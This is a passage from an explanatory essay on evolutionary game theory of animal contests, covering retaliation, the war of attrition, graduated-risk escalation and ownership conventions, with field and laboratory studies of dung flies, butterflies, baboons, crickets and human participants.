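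Accidental attacks are a less dependable safeguard for retaliation. If one Retaliator attacks another by mistake, the second hits back and the first then does the same. With V = 4 and C = 10, the resulting fight is worth −3 to each. A Dove would have run away from the attack and got 0, so accidents that lead to full fights select against retaliation. Accidents select for retaliation if the animal that attacked by mistake backs down when its opponent hits back, because a Retaliator then gets 4 where a Dove would get 0.

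Kleshnina, McKerral and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes*, modeled errors in the three-strategy game with bacteria in mind. In their model, when the environment changes, each type sometimes behaves like one of the others, without learning to correct this. They found that any mixture of Doves and Retaliators can persist when there are no errors, though a disturbance may destroy it. With errors, the winner depended on which types made them and how often. Doves took over in one case where conditions changed abruptly. Retaliators could take over when Hawks and Doves behaved almost at random and Retaliators mostly kept to their own strategy.

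Even where testing restores retaliation, it may not last. In *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981) analyzed a simplified version of the 1973 game, in which the Prober-Retaliator probes but retreats when attacked. If the prize is worth more than the time two animals waste displaying for it, the population evolves toward Retaliators. Mice can then increase by drift until other types invade, after which the population may return to Retaliators and the cycle can repeat.

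The cycle stops if the two animals' displays together cost more than the prize is worth. In one example from Schuster and colleagues, V = 4 and C = 10, as here, and a long display costs each animal 3. Two Retaliators then average −1 against each other. A Bully does better against a Retaliator, getting 0, because it runs away as soon as the Retaliator hits back. Bullies therefore spread, but Retaliators win 4 from each Bully they meet, so the population settles at two-thirds Retaliators and one-third Bullies. Both earn about 0.7, while a Dove or a Hawk would average about −0.7. Drift no longer threatens retaliation, because there are always Bullies to exploit the Doves.

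## Waiting contests and contests of graduated risk

The hawk-dove game gives two Doves an average of V/2 each, which leaves out the time and energy they spend displaying. If neither animal attacks, the one that displays longer wins. Maynard Smith analyzed such contests in his 1974 paper, and biologists call his model the war of attrition.

### The war of attrition

An animal's limit is how long it will wait if its opponent doesn't give up first. Waiting lowers both animals' payoffs equally, so we can measure a limit by how much waiting that long would lower an animal's payoff. The contest ends when the animal with the lower limit, m, gives up. The loser's payoff is then −m, and the winner's is V − m, however high its own limit was.

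No fixed limit on the cost an animal will accept is stable. Suppose the prize is worth V = 4 and every animal gives up at a cost of 1. Each wins half its contests and averages 2 − 1 = 1. A mutant that holds out slightly longer wins every time and gets 3, so limits rise. Holding out slightly longer is still better when everyone else gives up at 2 or 3. Once limits pass 4, winning costs more than the prize is worth, and a mutant that leaves at once gets 0 while the others average less than −2. But if nearly all animals leave at once, one that waits a moment longer wins nearly every contest.

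In a stable population, then, limits must vary. Let p(x) be the probability density of limits, so that p(x)dx is the share of animals that give up between x and x + dx. Against this population, an animal with limit m averages

E(m) = ∫₀ᵐ (V − x)p(x)dx − m∫ₘ^∞ p(x)dx

The first integral covers opponents that give up earlier, and the second covers those that outlast it. All limits in use must do equally well, so E(m) cannot change with m. Setting its derivative to zero gives

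Vp(m) = ∫ₘ^∞ p(x)dx

The left side is the gain from waiting a little longer, because the opponent might give up just then. The right side is the cost of the extra wait, which the animal pays only if its opponent is still there. Of the opponents still there, a fraction 1/V must therefore give up per unit of cost, however long the contest has already lasted. A constant rate of giving up produces the exponential distribution:

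p(x) = (1/V)exp(−x/V)

With V = 4, about 22% of animals give up before spending 1, and 37% are prepared to spend more than 4, the value of the prize. Spending more than the prize is worth can make sense because an animal that has already spent 4 can't get it back by leaving, and its prospects from then on are the same as they were at the start.

*Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) derives an average payoff of zero, because an animal that gives up immediately gets 0 and every other limit must earn the same. Adding up the costs gives the same result. A contest lasts beyond x only if both animals have limits above x, which has probability exp(−2x/V), so each pays V/2 on average and together they spend V, the full value of the prize.

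Every limit earns 0 against this population, so stability depends on the second clause of the definition of an ESS, which requires residents to do better against a mutant than the mutant does against itself. For a mutant with fixed limit m, the difference is 2V·exp(−m/V) − 3V/2 + m. When V = 4, this is at least about 0.77 for every m, so no mutant with a fixed limit can invade.

Individuals could produce the exponential distribution by having a constant chance of leaving at each moment. A population of animals with different fixed limits could also produce it, but Maynard Smith and Parker pointed out that sexual reproduction would prevent most kinds of inheritance from maintaining exactly the right proportions. As evidence for the model, Maynard Smith cited a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish by M. J. A. Simpson. The fish's contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and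 loser behaved much alike until close to the end. (An animal that showed how long it meant to wait would help its opponent decide whether to stay.)

The hawk-dove game also changes if waiting reduces fitness. If two Doves fight a war of attrition, they average 0 each instead of V/2, while a Dove that meets a Hawk still leaves at once and gets 0. Hawks and Doves then do equally well when Hawks make up 2V/(V + C) of the population. With V = 4 and C = 10, that is 57% instead of 40%, and injuries occur in 33% of contests instead of 16%. Much of the restraint in the original game therefore depends on Doves losing little fitness when they display.

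### Would such a population starve?

When two animals contest a piece of food, V is the winner's advantage over the loser, which is only the energy that the loser must spend to find a similar item. Maynard Smith made this point in reply to the objection that two animals that together spend V would burn all the energy they eat. If the food contains 100 units of energy and finding another piece takes 4, then V = 4, and the two animals together spend 4 units on average, not 100. An average payoff of zero means that an animal does no better than if it had walked away from every contest, which may still leave it well fed.

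This seems right as long as other food is easy to find. But if rivals contest nearly everything, an animal that walks away may soon be in another long contest. Eriksson, Lindgren and Lundh modeled this case in *War of attrition with implicit time cost* (2004). In their model, waiting has no direct cost, but an animal in one contest can't enter another. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets a smaller amount, k. When all waiting times have equal payoffs, each animal gets what it would get by giving up at once in every contest and taking k each time.

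The share of the population engaged in contests is then (1 − k)/(1 + k), which is a third when k = 0.5 and 82% when k = 0.1. As k approaches zero, waits grow without limit and the average payoff falls toward zero, so a population could waste nearly everything if losers had almost nothing to fall back on. When k was below about 0.17, the mix of waiting times in simulated populations of randomly meeting animals kept cycling instead of settling.

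Even a well-fed population loses from these contests. If the animals could settle each contest by a coin toss, with the loser leaving at once, each would gain V/2 on average, or 2 in the example. They could use a visible difference, such as which animal arrived first, instead of a coin.

### The graduated risk game

In the graduated risk game, which Maynard Smith and Parker introduced in 1976, continuing a fight risks injury, whereas animals in a war of attrition are never injured. Each animal chooses how far it will let the fight escalate. The fight grows more dangerous until one animal is seriously injured or the lower of the two limits is reached. If neither has been injured by then, the animal with the lower limit retreats and the other gets V. If one is injured first, the other wins. Both are equally likely to be injured, so in that case each averages (V − C)/2, or −3 in the example,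 as in a fight between two Hawks.

This model is the closest of these to brinkmanship. Like the people in Schelling's rocking boat, each animal chooses how much risk of disaster to accept, but does not choose the disaster itself.

Let x be the chance that nobody is hurt if a fight goes all the way to a given limit. A low x therefore means a bold animal. Write a for C/V, the cost of injury relative to the prize. If a is greater than 1, limits in the stable population have the distribution

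p(x) = ((a − 1)/2)x^((a − 3)/2)

Maynard Smith and Parker found the stable mixture of escalation limits by requiring every limit to have the same expected payoff, and confirmed its stability by computer simulation. If C is less than V, no such mixture exists and escalating as far as possible is always the best strategy.

An animal that retreats gets 0, so in a stable population continuing must also be worth 0 at every stage. Suppose V = 4 and C = 10, and the next small step carries a 1% chance that one animal is injured. Each animal is equally likely to be injured, so an injury is worth (4 − 10)/2 = −3 to each on average, and the risk lowers each animal's expected payoff by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. The opponent must therefore have a 0.75% chance of retreating during the same step, since 0.0075 × 4 = 0.03. This applies to both animals, so for each 1% chance of injury there is a 1.5% chance that one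 of them retreats. Injury therefore comes first in 1/(1 + 1.5) = 40% of contests.

For any V and C, the chance of a retreat is a − 1 times the chance of an injury, so injury comes first in 1/a = V/C of contests. The distribution of limits gives the same answer. The share of animals with a limit of x or below is x^((a − 1)/2). The more cautious animal, whose x is higher, determines how far the fight can go. In a random pair, the higher x averages (a − 1)/a, so the chance of injury is 1/a.

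In the hawk-dove game, serious injury requires two Hawks, so it occurs in only (V/C)² of contests, or 16%. In the graduated risk game, an animal can always gain on a cautious opponent by accepting a little more risk, so almost every contest involves some danger. Each animal wins V half the time. A fraction V/C of contests end in an injury, and each animal is the injured one in half of those. Its average payoff is V/2 − C × V/(2C) = 0, so the expected loss from injury cancels the expected gain from the prize, just as the loss from waiting does in the war of attrition.

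In contests of graduated risk, more dangerous weapons make animals more cautious. With C = 10, about 59% of animals would continue past the point where an injury becomes more likely than not. With C = 20, only 25% would, and injuries occur in 20% of contests instead of 40%. But the average payoff stays at 0, because each injury is twice as harmful. Doubling C eventually raised the average payoff from 1.2 to 1.6 in the hawk-dove game, but it has no such benefit when animals can compete by taking slightly more risk than their opponents.

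Sorokin and Winter (2026) analyzed a very similar game in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, with international crises in mind. The side that concedes gets 1, the winner gets 1 + θ, and both get 0 if disaster strikes before either concedes. If θ is known and is the same for both sides, they avoid disaster with probability 2/(2 + θ). The graduated risk game corresponds to θ = 2V/(C − V). In the running example θ is 1.33, which again gives a 60% chance that nobody is hurt.

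In Sorokin and Winter's model, making each step of escalation more dangerous does not change the chance of disaster, because both sides stop at an earlier step. (The economist Barry Nalebuff found a similar result in 1986.) The same holds for the graduated risk game if C stays the same, since animals choose how much risk to accept, not which tactics to use. Sorokin and Winter conclude that hotlines and buffer zones do not necessarily prevent disaster just by making escalation less risky, although they may help in other ways.

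Higher stakes make disaster more likely, but better knowledge of one's own stakes makes it less likely. In one example, θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 for each side. If neither side knows anything more about its own θ, they avoid disaster 29% of the time. If each knows its own θ exactly, they avoid it 53% of the time. Knowledge helps because the confrontation ends as soon as either side gives up, and a side that knows it has little to gain gives up early. This result requires the two sides' stakes to be independent. If both sides start out equally well informed, a small improvement in just one side's knowledge also makes disaster less likely. But if one side already knows more than the other, even a small improvement in one side's knowledge can make disaster more likely.

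### When one side has more to gain

Real opponents often differ in how much they value a resource and how much they lose by waiting. Suppose a territory is worth 6 to animal A, which loses 3 for every minute it displays, and 4 to animal B, which loses only 1 per minute. A's losses equal the territory's value to it after two minutes, and B's do so after four. We would therefore expect B to persist and A to leave, even though A values the territory more. Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, reached the general conclusion that the animal with the higher ratio of value to rate of loss should fight on and the other should retreat.

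But the opposite arrangement can also sustain itself. If A is prepared to wait five minutes, B would have to wait that long for a territory worth only four minutes of waiting, so B does best to leave at once. A then gets the territory without having to wait. For contests in which only the values differ, Maynard Smith and Parker called such outcomes paradoxical and showed that they can be stable. They also found that a population that initially ignores the difference will evolve toward the common-sense outcome.

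A's readiness to wait five minutes has no effect on A's fitness as long as B always leaves, so selection does not maintain it. It can drift, just as retaliation can drift away in a population where nobody attacks. According to Parker and Rubenstein, rare mistakes and mutations put it back under selection. Occasionally a B stays when it should have left, and A may then lose up to 15 over a territory worth 6. Selection adjusts A's persistence to a level at which the paradoxical arrangement is no longer stable. This testing removes A's threat because the threat isn't worth carrying out, although testing can protect a Retaliator's threat.

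This argument assumes that the animals can tell who has more to gain. Often they cannot, because an animal may know how hungry it is but not how hungry its opponent is. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, studied contests between two visibly different groups, such as birds of two colors, in which each animal knows only its own value for the prize. Suppose these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. In one equilibrium, color makes no difference and an animal waits longer the more it values the prize. Contests are then less wasteful than in the original model. On average, the prize is worth 2/3 to the winner, and the two animals together lose 1/3 by waiting.

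In infinitely many other equilibria, one color is more persistent than the other. In one, a bird of the passive color that values the prize at 0.9 gives up at the same moment as a bird of the aggressive color that values it at 0.5. Nalebuff and Riley suggested that such equilibria could explain pecking orders in which low-ranking animals occasionally mount a serious challenge. They contrasted their result with the work of Maynard Smith and Parker and of Hammerstein and Parker (*The asymmetric war of attrition*, 1981), which dealt with contests where both sides know who gains more from winning.

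The most extreme equilibrium, in which one color never gives up and the other always leaves at once, is not evolutionarily stable. An aggressive bird that would eventually give up does just as well as one that never would, because no opponent stays long enough to reveal the difference. Nalebuff and Riley showed that only one equilibrium remains if there is a small chance that any animal, once in a contest, will never give in. If values have the same distribution in both groups, color makes no difference in that equilibrium. If the groups differ, Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, found that small disturbances of this kind can select a very lopsided outcome, in which the side perceived as weaker almost always leaves at once.

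### Struggles between dung flies

Male dung flies gather around fresh cattle droppings, where females come to lay their eggs. Maynard Smith and Parker reported that the times when searching males left a dropping fitted the exponential curve, and that males that left early had about the same mating success as males that left late. But those males were competing with many others at once and were not contesting a particular female.

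*Dung Fly Struggles* (Parker and Thompson, 1980) tested the model on fights between two male dung flies. After mating, a male stays on the female and guards her while she lays. The last male to mate fertilizes about 80% of the eggs still to be laid, so another male can gain a lot by displacing the guarding male. In 92 to 93% of attacks, the attacker leaves almost immediately. But if he touches the female, a struggle begins in which he tries to pry the guarding male off.

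These flies are a good test because both V and the cost of fighting can be expressed in eggs. Time spent around a dropping is worth about 0.23 eggs per minute to a male. Parker and Thompson estimated that struggling uses energy 5 to 100 times as fast as searching. They put the value of winning at 3 to 22.5 eggs, depending on whether the male was the holder or the attacker and whether the female had begun to lay.

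The length of a struggle shows only the loser's limit, but in the model these lengths should still follow an exponential curve, with an average loss of V/2 to each male. The 69 struggles that Parker and Thompson timed fitted such a curve well. Their average of 28.2 seconds implied a V of between 1.1 and 21.6 eggs, which agrees with the separate estimate, although the agreement did not hold within categories.

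| Struggles | Number | Average length | Exponential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 28.2 seconds | Yes |
| During mating, holder won | 29 | 17.0 seconds | Yes |
| During mating, attacker won | 3 | – | Too few to tell |
| During egg-laying, holder won | 23 | 24.5 seconds | Only without one very long struggle |
| During egg-laying, attacker won | 14 | 37.9 seconds | No |

Some categories have small samples, and the fitness lost by fighting is uncertain by a factor of twenty, so the curves alone aren't enough to rule out the model. Holders won 52 struggles and attackers only 17, which is harder to reconcile with the model because each side should win about half the time in a war of attrition between equals. Parker and Thompson concluded that the males were probably assessing each other's strength as they fought, and that the good overall fit was misleading.

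In *Dung fly struggles*, a follow-up that supported the earlier work, Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker (1981) found that attackers gave up sooner when the holder, the male guarding the female, was larger relative to themselves. Two small males fought for about as long as two large ones, so the effect depended on relative size. Holders persisted longer when they had been guarding for less time and more eggs therefore remained to be laid. Attackers' persistence did not depend on the number of eggs remaining, which they apparently could not judge.

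The symmetric war of attrition may still describe some fights. Parker and Thompson noted that some opponents must be so closely matched that neither can detect a difference. Unless such animals can settle the contest some other way, they can only wait each other out.

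## Ownership as a way of settling contests

Two evenly matched animals need not wait each other out if both can see some difference between them, such as which arrived first, and let it decide the contest. Maynard Smith and Parker called such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry if it affects neither the animals' strength nor the value of winning. They gave no real example, because any actual difference probably has some effect, but they showed that a difference with no effect could settle contests. So if owners are only slightly stronger than intruders, intruders may leave partly because ownership itself settles the contest.

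### Adding owners to the hawk-dove game

A Bourgeois escalates when it is the owner and behaves like a Dove when it is the intruder. An Anti-Bourgeois does the reverse. Suppose that every animal is the owner in half of its contests. With V = 4 and C = 10, the payoffs to the strategy on the left are:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Bourgeois | Against an Anti-Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
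| Hawk | −3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −1.5 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Anti-Bourgeois | −1.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 2 |

When two Bourgeois meet, one is the owner and the other the intruder, so they never fight. Each gets 4 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 2.0. A Hawk in this population also gets 4 as owner, but as an intruder it meets an owner that fights and loses 3 on average, so it earns only 0.5 overall. A Dove gets 0 as an intruder. As an owner it only displays, so the intruder stays and displays too, and the Dove averages 2 instead of 4, which gives it 1.0 overall. An Anti-Bourgeois does worst, because it attacks owners that fight back and doesn't defend what it owns. Bourgeois is therefore an ESS, since all three alternatives earn strictly less against Bourgeois than Bourgeois does.

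The mixture of 40% Hawks and 60% Doves stops being stable once animals can tell owners from intruders. A rare Bourgeois animal earns 1.2 in that population, like everyone else. But Bourgeois animals average 2.0 against each other, while the mixture of Hawks and Doves averages 0.8 against them, so the strategy spreads once they start to meet each other. As it replaces the other two, injuries fall from 16% of contests to none, and the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 2.0.

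The same convention works in a war of attrition. Owners must be prepared to wait until waiting has cost them more than V, and intruders must leave at once. In the hawk-dove game, the convention fails if V is greater than C, because an intruder then does better to attack an owner than to retreat. (Alan Grafen raised a different objection, which is that animals that never get to be owners have little reason to respect ownership.)

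Nobody fights in a Bourgeois population, but intruders hold back only because owners would fight if attacked. An intruder loses 3 on average in a fight and gains 4 if the owner runs, so attacking is better on average than retreating when fewer than 4/7 of owners (about 57%) would fight.

Selection maintains owners' readiness to fight as long as intruders wait to see what an owner does, because an owner that only displays has to share. But if intruders leave as soon as they see an owner, an owner that would run from an attack does as well as one that would fight. Owners that would run can then become more common by drift, as Doves can among Retaliators. Attacking becomes advantageous once 43% of owners would run, whereas Hawks can invade a population of Retaliators and Doves only when 71% are Doves. The threshold is lower for intruders because an intruder that does not attack gets nothing,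 while an animal in a peaceful population of Retaliators and Doves gets 2.

Anti-Bourgeois is exactly as stable as Bourgeois. Two Anti-Bourgeois also average 2.0 without fighting, while a Hawk among them averages 0.5 and a Dove 1.0. The payoffs don't depend on which animal is the owner, so any other visible difference between the two would work as well. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, give the example of a rule that the animal facing the sun backs down. If both conventions are present in a population, the more common one does better and spreads, so which one a species ends up with should be a matter of luck.

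Biologists find that owners tend to win in animals from sea urchins to mammals. Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species in which owners regularly gave way to intruders.

### Why Anti-Bourgeois is rare

Maynard Smith suggested in 1982 that Anti-Bourgeois animals would swap places so often that they would have no time to breed. Suppose raising a brood takes ten days and intruders turn up at random, one every five days on average. A Bourgeois owner can stay and finish its brood, but an Anti-Bourgeois owner has only about a 14% chance of going ten days without an intruder.

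A population like this would do badly, but its convention can still be stable, because an owner that refuses to leave has to fight an intruder that attacks. Constant swapping could even make resistance less attractive, since an owner that expects to lose its territory soon gives up little by leaving now. Kokko and colleagues found that Anti-Bourgeois is stable when animals without a territory survive well and find a new one quickly. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2021) also cites a later model by Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt in which the fitness lost by swapping places does not always eliminate Anti-Bourgeois.

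Another possible explanation is that animals sometimes can't tell who the owner is, for instance because the owner was away when the other animal arrived. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* (Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt, 2014) models animals that search for sites over many rounds, with a fixed chance that an intruder believes it is the owner. An animal benefits if it holds a site at the end, though less if it is injured, and an injured animal without a site cannot search for one. In earlier work on repeated contests, Bourgeois evolved only if owners were more likely than intruders to win fights. Mistakes about ownership made it easier for Bourgeois to evolve without this advantage.

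However, mistakes about ownership lower the average payoff, because two Bourgeois that both believe they are the owner will fight. If 10% of intruders make this mistake in the simple game above, the average payoff falls from 2.0 to 1.5. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues concluded that mistakes do not fully explain why Anti-Bourgeois is so rare.

Kokko and colleagues questioned the assumption that V and C are fixed. The value of a territory depends on how long an owner can expect to keep it, which depends on how often other animals attack. In their model, only owners can breed. Animals without a territory, called floaters, can wait for an owner to die or try to take over an occupied territory. If both the owner and the floater are willing to fight, they do, and the loser may die. The model then calculates how many floaters there are and how long they must wait for a vacancy.

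When floaters attack more often, more of them die, so the survivors face less competition for vacancies and gain more by waiting. Owners, however, gain more by defending their territories, because a territory is more valuable when fewer floaters are left to challenge its owner.

Anti-Bourgeois was still stable in the model whenever complete respect for ownership was, but populations rarely evolved it. Kokko and colleagues started with animals that always fought, and drew 1,000 random combinations of death rates, injury risk and the speed at which floaters find territories. The animals went on fighting whenever they met in 398 cases, evolved complete or partial respect for owners in 592, and became Anti-Bourgeois in only 10. In those 10 cases, the death rate from causes other than fighting was on average 44 times as high for owners as for floaters, which must be very unusual in nature.

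Under partial respect for ownership, owners always defend their territories and floaters challenge them only some of the time. This is probably more realistic than the simple Bourgeois convention, since it is unclear why an animal that always retreats from owners would intrude at all.

The result depends on where evolution starts. Kokko and colleagues argue that universal fighting is a reasonable starting point because peaceful sharing was never stable in their model, so a population was unlikely to have been in that state. Some other starting points lead to Anti-Bourgeois, but this explanation still seems stronger than the other two because it shows how a population could come to respect ownership without assuming that owners have an advantage.

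### When intruders can choose whom to visit

Anti-Bourgeois arises easily under other conditions. Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, simulated agents that each visit one other agent per round and play a game with the same structure as hawk-dove. Each agent learns separately how to act as a host, how to act as a visitor, and whom to visit. The more an action has earned, the more likely the agent is to repeat it, although older experience gradually counts for less and agents sometimes choose at random.

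When agents visited each other at random and hosts and visitors had the same payoffs, about half the simulations ended with Bourgeois and half with Anti-Bourgeois. When agents could learn whom to visit, Anti-Bourgeois was by far the most common outcome. It remained common even when the payoffs somewhat favored Bourgeois.

Suppose one agent happens to play Dove at home more often than the others. Visitors do well there, so they return more often and learn to play Hawk when visiting. Since the host now meets mostly Hawks, it learns to play Dove at home even more reliably. Once a few such hosts discover each other, they also learn to play Hawk when visiting, and the rest of the population follows.

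This depends on hosts staying where they are after they give way. An animal that surrenders its territory is no longer the host, so visitors can't keep coming back to it, and it may never find another territory. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ if territories were scarce and necessary for survival or breeding. They conclude that animals probably defend territories because holding one is valuable in itself, and that the model is closer to human customs in which a host gives way to a guest.

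A small advantage for owners could also explain why Bourgeois is more common. Suppose owners win 55% of fights and the population is at the old mixture, in which owners and intruders each escalate 40% of the time. Both then average 1.2 by displaying, but owners average 1.48 by escalating, while intruders average 0.92. Selection therefore makes owners escalate more and intruders escalate less, which moves the population toward Bourgeois.

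The same advantage would not destabilize a population that was already Anti-Bourgeois, because an owner that resisted an attack would average −2.3 and would still do better to leave. With V = 4 and C = 10, Maynard Smith and Parker's formula implies that Anti-Bourgeois remains stable until owners win more than 71% of fights. But they thought populations were more likely to arrive at the common-sense convention, both here and when the two sides differ in what they stand to gain.

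### Experiments with owners and intruders

It is hard to tell from ordinary observation whether ownership settles a contest. When John Krebs removed male great tits from their territories in a wood, males from outside took their places. These males could breed more successfully in the wood than in hedgerows, yet they had previously left the owners alone. Maynard Smith and Parker pointed out that the owners might have had priority because they were there first, because they were larger or older, or because the birds had already settled their ranks in winter flocks.

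An experiment by Hans Kummer on hamadryas baboons came closer to separating these possibilities. A male of this species keeps one or more females to himself. Kummer put a male together with a female he had never met and left them for 15 minutes to form a bond, while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, that male avoided a conflict and left the female to the first. Kummer later reversed the two males' roles and used another female. Again, the male that had arrived first kept the female.

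Since each male gave way when he came second, a fixed difference in strength cannot explain the result. Maynard Smith and Parker considered this a clear case of an almost uncorrelated asymmetry. They allowed that the first male might have had slightly more to gain from keeping the female, because he had already spent energy winning her over.

If ownership settles contests, two animals that both think they are the owner should fight. Maynard Smith and Parker report that the biologist Gilbert tested this with swallowtail butterflies in California, whose males occupy hilltops where females come to mate. Normally a male that arrives at an occupied hilltop leaves without a long contest. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks and kept each in the dark on the other days. When he released both on the same day, they fought a long, physically damaging contest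 before one left.

The Bourgeois strategy would produce this outcome, but so would a tendency to fight harder for places an animal has learned to value. Each male had spent a total of seven days on the hilltop. The test also involved only two butterflies, and Maynard Smith and Parker knew of it from a personal communication.

The best-known experiment is Nicholas Davies's 1978 study of speckled wood butterflies. Males perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and watch for females. Leimar and McNamara describe how Davies netted the owner of a sunspot, waited until another male had arrived, and then released the first. The two males flew together briefly, and the new owner won every time. Males seemed to fight as owners only while they held a sunspot, and to give up once another male had taken it.

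Later studies did not support this. In *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, Wickman and Wiklund (1983) filmed males fighting aggressively over sunspots. Encounters lasted an average of 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days and were shorter later. In field observations that Leimar and McNamara cite, an owner that had left for a while typically won his sunspot back from the male that had moved in.

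For a time, it seemed possible that both sets of results were right. According to the University of Maryland's *Do ownership conventions really exist?*, Davies studied butterflies in England, while the long battles took place in Sweden. Sunspots in England might have been too short-lived to be worth a serious fight. The most important evidence therefore comes from *Residency effects in animal contests* (Kemp and Wiklund, 2004), which reports experiments on two physically different populations. Kemp and Wiklund concluded that the butterflies do not use residency as an arbitrary cue, and ruled out the idea that residents win because the sun has warmed their flight muscles.

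Kemp and Wiklund think that naturally aggressive males win sunspots and become residents, and that winning then makes them more likely to win again. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* provides some support for this. In that study, among males that had never been in a territorial contest, more active males were more likely to win, while age and body shape made little difference.

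Sunspots are also worth fighting for. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* (2007), Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues put a resident male, a non-resident male and virgin females in a large enclosure with one sunspot. Residents mated about twice as often, mainly because males usually found females when they flew through the sunspot. Leimar and McNamara describe an experiment in a large outdoor cage in which males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer and so were more likely to win.

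These flights may not even be contests. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* (2026) suggests that males chase other males according to how attractive they find them. An unattractive male would then appear to win because his opponent soon loses interest and leaves. If this is right, we can learn little about ownership from these butterflies.

### Spiders that give way to intruders

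A possible example of Anti-Bourgeois is a Mexican social spider, *Oecobius civitas*, which J. Wesley Burgess described in 1976. A spider driven from its hiding place may enter another spider's. The occupant does not attack but runs out and looks for a new refuge, where it may displace a third spider. These displacements may continue through much of the group.

We can't tell whether these spiders follow Anti-Bourgeois, though their behavior looks like a rule that the intruder wins. An Anti-Bourgeois intruder must also be ready to fight if the owner stays, and these owners leave. If another refuge is easy to find, V may be so small that the occupant would rather move than face even a slight risk. The spiders would then need no convention. Kokko and colleagues mention the spiders as one of their two cases, but note that others have questioned the example. Their second case is the goldeye, a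 North American fish that biologists observed in captivity.

### Are owners stronger, or do they want it more?

Leimar and McNamara think owners usually win because they are better fighters or because they value the resource more. Better fighters would tend to become owners because they win more fights for territories. Owners may value a territory more because they have learned where to find food or have already dealt with the neighbors.

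Several experiments show that possession can make animals fight harder. *The Decision to Fight or Flee* describes submissive male crickets that became highly aggressive after occupying an artificial shelter, and often beat aggressive intruders. The change was detectable after two minutes, strongest after fifteen, and faded about fifteen minutes after the experimenters removed the shelter. A cricket's strength is unlikely to change that quickly, so occupying the shelter probably changes its motivation to fight.

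*The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome* reports that resident males of an Australian lizard usually beat larger intruders. The researchers controlled diet and body temperature, and their design ruled out residents simply being better fighters. But the lizards often wrestled, which they wouldn't have needed to do if both accepted that the resident should win. Residents may have won because they knew the territory better or had more to lose.

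Other species are harder to interpret. In the butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina*, residents won 99% of contests, according to *Contest behavior in territorial male butterflies*. This may not reflect a convention, because the winners were also older, and contests lasted longer when the two males were closer in age. In *Do morphological and physiological characteristics of males of the dragonfly Macrothemis imitans determine the winner of territorial contests?*, residents won every dispute, and the researchers found no physical trait that predicted which males were residents. A convention could explain this, but so could greater motivation among residents.

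Kokko and colleagues' review lists species in which owners tend to win, whatever the reason. Fabbri and colleagues count 84 species in the review as following a Bourgeois convention, which is a stronger claim than the review supports. Kokko and colleagues found that most studies comparing strength with residency concluded that strength mattered more. The effect of residency was clearest when opponents were of similar size, when stronger animals tended to become residents, or when holding the place made an animal stronger, as holding a burrow can.

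However, most of these studies may have missed the contests in which a convention matters most. If intruders respect ownership, they leave without a fight, and researchers who record only fights don't count those encounters. One study of cichlid fish excluded all encounters in which the intruder retreated without fighting, and these made up 95% of the total. Counting all of them would also be a mistake, since some of the fish may only have been passing through.

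Kokko and colleagues recommend separating an animal's willingness to start a fight from its chance of winning. Kemp and Wiklund's butterflies always contested a sunspot immediately, so they apparently did not respect ownership, even though residents tended to win. If an animal held back before any fight began, that would be better evidence of a convention.

A convention of respecting ownership can also coexist with differences in strength and value. In one version of Kokko and colleagues' model, floaters challenged owners in only about 40% of encounters when all animals were equally strong, so some respect for ownership arose without any difference in strength. When half the animals were born stronger and always beat the weaker ones, 94% of owners were strong compared with 48% of floaters, and respect for ownership increased, with floaters challenging owners only 23% of the time.

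For the species biologists have studied most closely, the evidence favors differences in strength or motivation over a purely arbitrary rule. Kummer's baboons are the best evidence against strength as a complete explanation, but they don't rule out motivation. Kemp and Wiklund suspect that no animal follows ownership as a pure convention. That is quite possible, but intruders may still avoid many fights because they expect owners to resist.

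### Earned and unearned possession among people

With people, an experimenter can make the payoffs the same for owners and intruders. Fabbri and colleagues did this with 474 participants, mostly university students in Rome. Participants played 30 rounds in groups of six, each round against a randomly chosen member of their group. The prize was 50 tokens. If both players escalated, each lost 25, and if neither did, each got 15. If only one escalated, that player got all 50 and the other got nothing. The instructions avoided words such as "property" and "owner" and called the two options A and B.

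Before each game, something set the two players apart. There were five versions of the experiment, with different participants in each.

| Version | Difference between the players | How it arose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | One held the 50 tokens | Chance | Possessors usually favored, but less consistently |
| Treasure Trove | One held the 50 tokens | Found a hidden code first | Clear ownership convention |
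| Labor | One held the 50 tokens | Did better at a tedious computer task | Clear ownership convention, with the most aggressive possessors |
| Lucky Red | One was red, the other blue | Chance | No clear convention in most groups |
| Master Red | One was red, the other blue | Found a hidden code first | Clear convention favoring the finder |

In the Labor version, players had one minute to move as many on-screen sliders as they could to the right position, and whoever placed more received the tokens. Holding the tokens gave a player no advantage in the game that followed and did not change how much money was at stake. In theory, a group could therefore have adopted either convention, and colors should have worked as well as possession.

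Fabbri and colleagues found that players escalated more often when they held the tokens than when their opponent did. Possession consistently led groups toward Bourgeois and never toward Anti-Bourgeois, whereas random colors led to a clear convention in only one of fifteen groups. Thirty rounds may have been too few for a convention to form, but players evidently do not always use a visible difference to settle contests, even when they could.

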